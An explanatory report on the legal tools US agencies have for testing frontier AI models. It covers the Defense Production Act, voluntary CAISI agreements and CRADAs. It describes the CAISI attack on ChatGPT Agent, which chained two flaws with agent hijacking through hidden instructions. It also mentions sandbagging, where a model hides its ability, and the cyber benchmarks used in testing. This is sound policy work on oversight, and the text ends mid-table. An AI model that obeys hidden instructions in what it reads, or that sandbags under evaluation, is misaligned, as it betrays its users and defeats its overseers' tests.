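# Government testing of powerful AI models without the Defense Production Act: the legal tools available in the United States

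## What government testing involves and why it needs a legal basis

In government testing of AI models, a public body examines an AI system, usually to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm. The testing mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, a small center in the Commerce Department does most of this work. The department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Press reports since October 2026 use a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both bodies do pre-deployment testing, which means they examine a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public.

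Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers to report on their most powerful models. The DPA is a 1950 statute that lets the President direct private industry for national defense and collect information from it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and as of December 2026 no general federal law requires developers to hand over models for testing. The remaining tools are voluntary agreements, export controls, contract terms, older regulatory powers and state laws.

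### What a tester does

A tester first needs access to the model. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes between open and closed models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. Outsiders can reach closed models only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending prompts and receiving answers. A government needs nobody's permission to test a model once its weights are public. Access is harder to get for closed models, and for open models in the weeks before their release.

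*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a closed model. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer can also give the tester more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a way to turn off the safety filters or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter all of the model's internal states. Even white-box access doesn't require giving the government a copy of the weights, since testers can work on the developer's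 premises or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers.

To find out whether a model is good at hacking, a tester most needs a version that doesn't refuse requests. If the commercial product refuses to break into a server, the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

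There are two kinds of tests. A capability test measures what the model can do. In cybersecurity, the tester might have the model try to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, all on an isolated network, and record how far it gets. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model do what it should refuse. For this, the tester uses red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful or forbidden things in order to find its weaknesses.

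UK AISI runs both kinds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another, though the two came out six months apart. A good result on a safeguard test is therefore best read as an estimate of how much work an attacker would need to do.

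How much testers learn depends heavily on how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. The danger is a false negative, in which testers miss a harmful ability that the model has.

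Depth of access matters for the same reason. On open models, white-box methods have proved the most useful for uncovering hidden behavior, including possible "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed models. But their account relied on public information, and the agreements that CAISI announced in May support testing in classified settings, so the government may have had deeper access than the public record shows.

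Last, the tester passes on the results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer can use the findings to improve its product, but NIST describes such improvements as voluntary. CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the agreements as announced give it no way to make the company fix the model or withhold it.

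### Reporting, testing and licensing

Public debate about AI oversight often confuses three requirements for AI companies. Reporting means that the company tells the government what it is doing, such as training a very large model, and what its own safety tests found. Testing means that the government examines the model. Licensing means that the company needs the government's approval before it releases the model.

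Reporting, testing and licensing can each exist without the others. A company could file honest and complete reports for years without an official ever testing its models. A government could test a model and find it alarming, but the company could still release it on schedule if no rule made release depend on the result. A regulator could grant or refuse licenses based on company paperwork alone. Executive Order 14110 was a reporting measure. Executive Order 14409, which followed in 2026, offers voluntary testing. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

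The distinction also matters in court. A statute that lets an agency demand information about a product does not clearly let it demand a working copy, and it is even less clear that the statute lets the agency block the product's release.

### Why an agency needs authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. CAISI can invite a company to submit a model because the company can decline. An agency needs a statute that authorizes it to order the company to submit the model or to delay a release.

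The President cannot supply missing statutory authority through an executive order, which is an instruction to the executive branch. An order can tell agencies what to study, what to buy, whom to negotiate with and which of their existing powers to use, but it gives them no power over private companies that a statute or the Constitution does not already provide. In the classic example, the Supreme Court in 1952 struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Executive Order 14409 includes the standard requirement that agencies implement it "consistent with applicable law".

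A government that wants to compel testing therefore has to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as wartime production or the export of weapons technology. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and they may not defer to the agency merely because the statute is unclear. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, but the courts decide how far it extends.

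The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Courts that apply it look for clear authorization from Congress, rather than vague language, when the government claims a power of great economic or political significance. How far the doctrine binds the President is unsettled. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an emergency-powers statute allowing the President to "regulate" importation did not authorize tariffs. *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a sharp split in the majority over the doctrine. Only three of the six justices relied on it, and the law firm Dorsey notes that this part of the opinion is not precedent.

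The part of the opinion that all six justices joined may matter more for AI. They found, based on the statute's text, that a general power to regulate did not include the separate power to tax. A developer's lawyers could similarly argue that a power to collect industrial data, or to control exports, does not include a power to examine software before its domestic release. The parallel is imperfect because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, which gave the justices a reason for caution that a testing requirement would not. Still, an agency that uses an old statute this way should expect a court to read the text closely and without deferring to the agency's interpretation.

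### The test case and the four questions

Government testing raises few legal problems when a developer cooperates willingly. Refusal is harder to deal with, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the current voluntary framework may leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Suppose an American company has finished training a closed model with strong hacking ability. It has not announced the model, plans to release it within weeks, and would rather not submit it to a government tester. The company may have good-faith reasons for its reluctance. Testing takes up staff time and may delay the release, and deep access could expose trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that a federal store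 of sensitive model details could attract attackers. The company may also fear what the government would do with a bad result.

Four questions show how much use a legal tool would be against this company:

1. Can the government learn that the model exists?
2. Can it get access before release?
3. Can it act on a bad result?
4. Would the tool survive a lawsuit and a change of administration?

Before a government can test a model, it has to know that the model exists. A finished model can sit on a company's servers with no public sign of it. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in an early account of its approach that it chose models to assess by estimating their risk from inputs such as the computing power used in training. Outsiders can only guess at that figure unless the developer discloses it. The 2026 executive order does not solve this problem, because under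 its framework the developer asks the government whether a model qualifies.

The term "pre-deployment testing" covers very different levels of access. Testers who had only a few days with the commercial version, which still refuses harmful requests, would learn little about the model's hacking ability. A legal tool that secures a version without safeguards for a month is much more useful.

The government might act on a test result by privately warning the operators of power grids and hospitals, refusing to buy the model, cutting off foreign users or blocking the release. The power to take these steps can come from a different statute than the power to test, and can exist without it. In June 2026 the administration used an export-control letter to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though no law then required Anthropic to submit that model for testing.

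A president can end an executive order with one signature, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after less than fifteen months. A voluntary agreement is hard to challenge in court because it compels nobody, but for the same reason it does little about a company that refuses to sign. Institutions can also change under a single president. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes a CAISI that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), raises concern about independence because the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

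### Timeline to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- June 28, 2024: The Supreme Court decides *Loper Bright* and ends *Chevron* deference.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it later renegotiates, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
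- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- February 20, 2026: The Supreme Court decides *Learning Resources*.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a 30-day access window in place of the 90 days in an abandoned draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
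- June 2026: Anthropic suspends access to a frontier model after the export-control letter.
- June 25, 2026: A House committee advances a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: Trump and technology executives sign a voluntary accord that provides for independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
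- October 4, 2026: News breaks of a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, as Carter reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).
- October 12, 2026: A plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House becomes public, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- October 14, 2026: Senators Cantwell and Rounds urge the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).
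- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports on CAISI's informal line to the White House.

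## The Defense Production Act reporting requirement, 2023 to 2025

For a little under fifteen months, Executive Order 14110 gave the federal government a legal basis for demanding safety information from AI developers. The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which agencies had mostly used to survey the defense industry. The order has since been revoked, but section 705 remains in force, with an expiry date that Congress has repeatedly postponed, so a future president could try to use it again.

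### The Act's three titles

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of the original seven titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a government contract and to fill it before its other orders. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies for companies that expand production of something the country needs for its defense. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions, the power to gather information, a procedure for voluntary agreements among companies, and the clause that makes most of the Act expire.

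All of this depends on the phrase "national defense", which now covers much more than weapons. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces how the phrase expanded from its 1950 meaning of military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose destruction would debilitate national security.

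Presidents of both parties have used the Act broadly. The Trump and Biden administrations invoked it for vaccines and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden did so again during a baby formula shortage. Its current uses have little to do with AI. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a payment toward a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

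Title III is of little use to a government that wants to test a reluctant company's model, because the company can turn down a subsidy. The compulsory powers are in Titles I and VII, and the Biden administration used only Title VII.

### Section 705

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from "any person", including companies, by regulation or subpoena. He can require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, premises and property. In practice, presidents delegate this power to agencies. The relevant agency here is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys.

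The main limit is that the information must help the government carry out or enforce the Act, though the President has discretion to judge what is "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose. The power also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before an agency starts an inquiry, someone with authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the agency must check that the government doesn't already have adequate data.

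If a company asks for confidential treatment of the information it submits, the government may not publish it unless the President determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully discloses the information faces a fine of up to $10,000. A company that refuses to answer faces the same maximum fine, and an individual who refuses can also go to prison for up to a year. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would raise both fines to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Either amount would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and its general counsel would worry more about a criminal conviction or a court order to comply with a subpoena.

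Agencies have historically used section 705 for one-off surveys. BIS picks an industry, sends a questionnaire to companies in it and writes an assessment. It assessed the artificial intelligence industry this way in 1994 (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS still surveys industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about the obstacles to 3D printing for defense.

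### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups. The first was companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against interference;
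- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The other group, anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster, had to report its location and computing power.

The order set interim reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because even a much smaller biological model might help someone design a pathogen. A cluster was covered if it sat in a single data center, had very fast internal connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

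Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the order called for results on a list of subjects. These included whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons, whether it could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and whether it could copy itself.

The order required a company to report the results of its own tests. It did not give the government a right to test anything, though commentators often describe it as a testing requirement. Commerce received neither a copy of the model nor an account to query it. The reporting clause also did not specify how thorough the tests had to be. When the requirement took effect, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. A developer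 that spent two days checking its model's hacking ability and found nothing alarming could have truthfully reported that result, and Commerce could not have run a longer test of its own.

### The threshold in numbers

Developers estimate the number of operations used to train a model as roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The factor of six includes two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

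Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That is 72 percent of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. With the same number of parameters, the model would have passed the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. The formula covers the main phase of training, and later reinforcement learning would add to the total.

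A model of this size can still be at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high. So if the 2023 threshold were still in force, it would miss some of the models the government most wants to know about, and outsiders would have trouble telling which ones.

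In the order's defense, it told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, so 10^26 was only a starting point. The cluster requirement would also have covered some of what the model threshold missed. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so they would take about a month. The developer of the 7.2 × 10^25 model might therefore have had to report its cluster. If so, officials would have known that the company could build such a model, but not that it had done so.

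The order is no longer in effect, but several state laws use the same computing threshold. As developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, any rule that relies on this fixed threshold covers fewer of the capable models.

### From the first survey to the revocation

In January 2024, BIS sent a one-off survey, a tool it already knew how to use, to selected AI companies. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have turned the survey into a permanent system.

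Under the proposed system, as Bullock describes it, a company would tell BIS every quarter whether it planned to conduct a sufficiently large training run, or to build or acquire a sufficiently large cluster, within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. If the answers were unclear, BIS could ask follow-up questions, with answers due within 7 days. BIS would have to ask about red-team results and the security of model weights, but the proposal expressly allowed it to ask about other subjects.

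If the training run for its strong hacking model was above the threshold, the reluctant company would have had to tell the government about the model before it existed, which no voluntary arrangement guarantees. BIS could then have used the 30-day questions to learn a good deal about what the company's own testers had found. But the rule gave BIS no access to the model and no power to delay it. An official who read an alarming report would have needed some other authority, or the company's cooperation, to act on it.

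The developers that commented on the proposal mostly asked for adjustments. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock concluded that the requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them.

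The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and it never took effect. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The rescission removed the instruction to use section 705 on AI developers but did not change the section itself. BIS could send AI companies another survey without a new law, as long as the Act is in force and the administration wants one.

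### Was the requirement legal?

No developer challenged the requirement in court before the order was revoked, so no judge ruled on it. The arguments about its legality still matter to anyone who wants to revive the requirement.

Bullock, who wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought a lawsuit was unlikely and would probably fail. He reasoned that the most likely plaintiffs, the companies subject to the rule, had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. He also argued that the Act is written broadly. Section 705 does not limit the government to one-time surveys. The Act's definition of national defense reaches well beyond military production, and presidents have used it that broadly for decades, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock quoted James Baker, a former chief judge of the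 military's highest appeals court, who expected controversy over using the section on AI companies but thought that "the authority it presents is strong."

The opposing view starts from the Act's purpose. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, told BIS that the Act was an emergency statute and should not be used for ordinary regulation. Mehra makes a more careful argument. She accepts that section 705 is broad, but points out that the information must serve the administration of the Act, which is meant to ensure that critical goods are available. AI was not in short supply. On her reading, the government used the order to collect information in preparation for future regulation, and the concerns it listed about discrimination, labeling and displaced workers had no clear connection to defense.

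Mehra also proposes that courts test whether an AI order under the DPA has a clear "nexus" to the purposes of the statute. A federal appeals court applied this test in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* to an order that President Clinton had issued under a broadly worded procurement law. She would require an AI order to address specific threats and tangible defense needs as well, and she warns that courts might apply the major questions doctrine.

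I think this is more persuasive against the order as a whole than against section 4.2.

The passages Mehra quotes about discrimination and labeling come from the order's opening statements of policy. The reporting section covered biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights, which are much easier to connect to protecting critical infrastructure. Mehra acknowledges that courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a guard against foreign adversaries.

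The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision doesn't obviously change this. The justices refused to read a power to tax into a power to regulate, whereas section 705 expressly grants the power that the order used to obtain information and require reports, and leaves the need for them to the President's discretion. BIS's explanation of why it wanted the information was the weaker point. BIS wanted to find out whether the government should stimulate the development of AI for defense, which is the kind of question that section 705 surveys have always covered. It also wanted to ensure that the models operated safely and reliably. This second reason sounds more like product regulation, and a challenger would have concentrated on it.

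Compelled testing is harder to base on the Act than a reporting duty. When the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the Act's titles in *Kicking the Tires* and found no clear basis for such a system. Title I concerns contracts, Title III concerns incentives, and Title VII is what they call a "potpourri" of provisions that help to administer the Act. They understand Title VII's information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and they conclude that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly under any title. This is compatible with Bullock's view, since he was defending a duty to answer questions.

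The government's best reply would probably rest on the word "property" in section 705, which allows inspection of a company's premises and property. Model weights on a company's servers are arguably both. On that reading, officials could inspect a model by running test prompts on site, on the company's own machines. But a useful test of hacking ability needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the company has no such version, the government would be asking it to make one, and a power to inspect property is a poor basis for that. Even if a court accepted the argument, section 705 would not let the government act on what it found.

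### The 2026 threat to use Title I

In February 2026 the government threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to agree, or he would invoke the DPA. The dispute later led the government to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a procurement measure based on other laws.

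*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) infers that Hegseth had Title I in mind and distinguishes the powers it grants. The priorities power, which defense agencies use routinely, lets the government have its orders filled first for things a company already sells. Title I also lets the President require a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has barely used it since, and courts have hardly tested it.

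Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could respond that it sold no such service to anyone. He thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the order might also violate the First Amendment.

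The same analysis applies to testing a model for dangerous abilities, although nobody in that dispute was asking to do so. Suppose the Commerce Department placed a priority order with the reluctant company for a month's access to its unreleased model with the safeguards removed. Commerce's regulation lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. The company would have a good argument that the government was ordering a new product, because it has not released the model to anyone and may never have offered a version without safeguards.

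A company that already gives CAISI such versions under a voluntary agreement would be in a weaker position, because it could hardly claim that it doesn't perform the service. It could still argue that doing a testing center a favor isn't the same as offering a product for sale. If lawyers came to believe that voluntary testing made a company easier to compel, some would advise against volunteering.

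Title I has other problems as a testing power. The government has to know about a model before it can order access to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must also make certain findings, including that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, a description that fits copper in 1951 better than software. If a test went badly, the priorities power would let the government have its own orders filled first but would not let it block sales to other customers. The allocation power might let it keep a product off the market, but only if a court agreed that the power to distribute scarce goods extends that far, which would be a very broad reading of language that has gone almost unused for seventy years.

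The threat may still work without a court's approval. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only needed it to be credible enough to change the company's behavior. A company that refuses a formal order risks criminal penalties, so it would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Some companies would agree to a test to avoid both the order and the court case.

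### The sunset and H.R. 7688

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized its expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five or six years and recently for a few months at a time. They lapsed in October 2025. *Public Law 119-37* (2025), enacted on November 12, revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended them to September 30.

The next extension came in a stopgap funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. The House cleared the stopgap, including the DPA extension, by 370 votes to 48, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

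Another stopgap was before the House as that date approached. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would fund the government until March 19, 2027. Extending funding would not automatically extend the DPA, because the Senate draft had changed the Act's sunset clause separately from the funding provisions. Congress would have to change that clause again.

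If the Act lapsed, Title I could no longer be used. The effect on section 705 is less clear. That section grants the power to gather information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward, but the sunset clause doesn't list it among the provisions that survive. An agency that sent out a survey during a lapse could therefore expect recipients to question its authority.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would end the short extensions by keeping the Act in force until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill. Its most important change for AI oversight would limit the President's use of the Title I priorities power to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president could still declare an emergency over AI,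 but could no longer threaten one company with Title I simply because he considered doing so necessary for defense.

The bill would keep the core of section 705, with higher fines and a ban on using it to collect sensitive personal information. It would also create a subcommittee within the interagency committee that oversees the Act to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect the national defense. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill would not require a developer to submit a model.

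### Section 708 and shared testing

Four parts of the Act never expire. They cover limits on wage and price controls, protection from liability for companies that comply with orders under the Act, the review of foreign investment, and voluntary agreements (section 708).

Section 708 deals with the antitrust risk that competitors face when they cooperate. Suppose several AI developers agree not to release any model with strong hacking ability until a government tester has had it for 30 days. The agreement might make everyone safer, but agreements among competitors to delay their products are suspect under antitrust law. The companies could face lawsuits from the government, customers, or smaller rivals.

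Under section 708, companies that make such an agreement with the government's sponsorship get a defense against antitrust claims. The President, or an official with delegated authority, must first find conditions that may directly threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs. The sponsoring agency must have rules for developing agreements, and government officials must oversee the meetings. The Attorney General, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. The defense covers only what the companies do under the agreement, so they couldn't use the meetings to discuss prices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies.

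For AI, an agreement could let developers pool their test questions, warn one another about methods that defeat safeguards, and share results on dangerous abilities with CAISI and each other. It could also set a common testing period before release, such as 30 days, so that companies would have less reason to refuse testing for fear that others in the group will release first.

However, a developer would lose nothing by staying out of the group and could gain customers while the members waited. The government cannot use Section 708 to make it join.

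## Voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to take part in testing, and American and British officials get most of their access to unreleased models by asking developers for it. Five large developers have publicly agreed to let CAISI test their models, and developers also work with UK AISI voluntarily.

### What a voluntary agreement is in law

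CAISI is part of NIST, and since 1986 Congress has let federal laboratories sign research agreements with companies, usually cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under the statute, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the government contributes staff, services, facilities or equipment, but no money. The company contributes similar resources and may add money. Both sides' contributions go toward specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Lending government testers a model for a month easily fits that description.

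The statute also addresses one of the main reasons a developer might refuse, the fear of losing trade secrets. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner. It can also protect the research results from disclosure for up to five years, including under the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have been trade secrets had they come from the company. An agency can extend this protection to 30 years for technologies that take unusually long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. A finding about how a model's safeguards fail could therefore stay secret until after the model is likely to have gone out of use.

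A CRADA has a drawback for the company as well, because the government normally gets a free license to use any invention that the company's employees make under the agreement. A careful lawyer would define the joint research narrowly, so that improvements to the model itself fall outside it.

CAISI has used this form at least once, in an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). The legal form of its agreements with the large developers is less clear. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. NIST calls the 2026 ones simply "agreements". The difference mainly affects confidentiality, since a company that signs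 only a memorandum has to rely on the memorandum's terms and on general trade secret law. A CRADA could in principle require a company to deliver a particular model, but only if the company had agreed to that term, and CRADAs usually let either side leave.

### The agreements since August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each agreement gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement didn't define a major model or specify how long before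 release the institute would get access.

At the time, NIST presented the agreements as building on Executive Order 14110. They were a kind of contract between a laboratory and two companies. The order ended five months later, but the agreements continued because they did not need its authority and the new administration chose to keep the testing center.

The Trump administration did change the center's purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to NIST, CAISI's assignments now include comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and looking for malign foreign influence in the adversaries'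 systems.

The agreements of May 5, 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reflect these priorities. CAISI also renegotiated its two older agreements to match its new instructions. The new agreements provide for testing before and after release, including on classified systems, and NIST describes them as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI. Like the 2024 announcement, the new one doesn't specify a minimum testing period or mention Meta.

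The known lead times before release vary widely. UK AISI had only days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it began work on the safeguards for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, two to three months before those products came out.

Few of CAISI's evaluations are public. Most of the individual model assessments on NIST's list of recent CAISI publications cover models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. For American models, the public has relied largely on what the developers choose to disclose about the testing.

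### What the tests found

OpenAI described one such test in detail. It involved ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browses the web for a user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Early access helped CAISI's testers learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version.

The testers found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first they thought other protections made both flaws unexploitable. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

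This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a capable company has missed. But customers could already use the product when CAISI found the flaws, so the test led to a patch and did not affect the release date. NIST (2025) also credits the work of CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not mention a postponed launch. No public account describes a CAISI finding delaying or stopping a release.

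The most complete recent test figures are for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had no announced agreement with CAISI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI tested it together and published their results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

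They ran two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

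The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (the best open model in June 2026) | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
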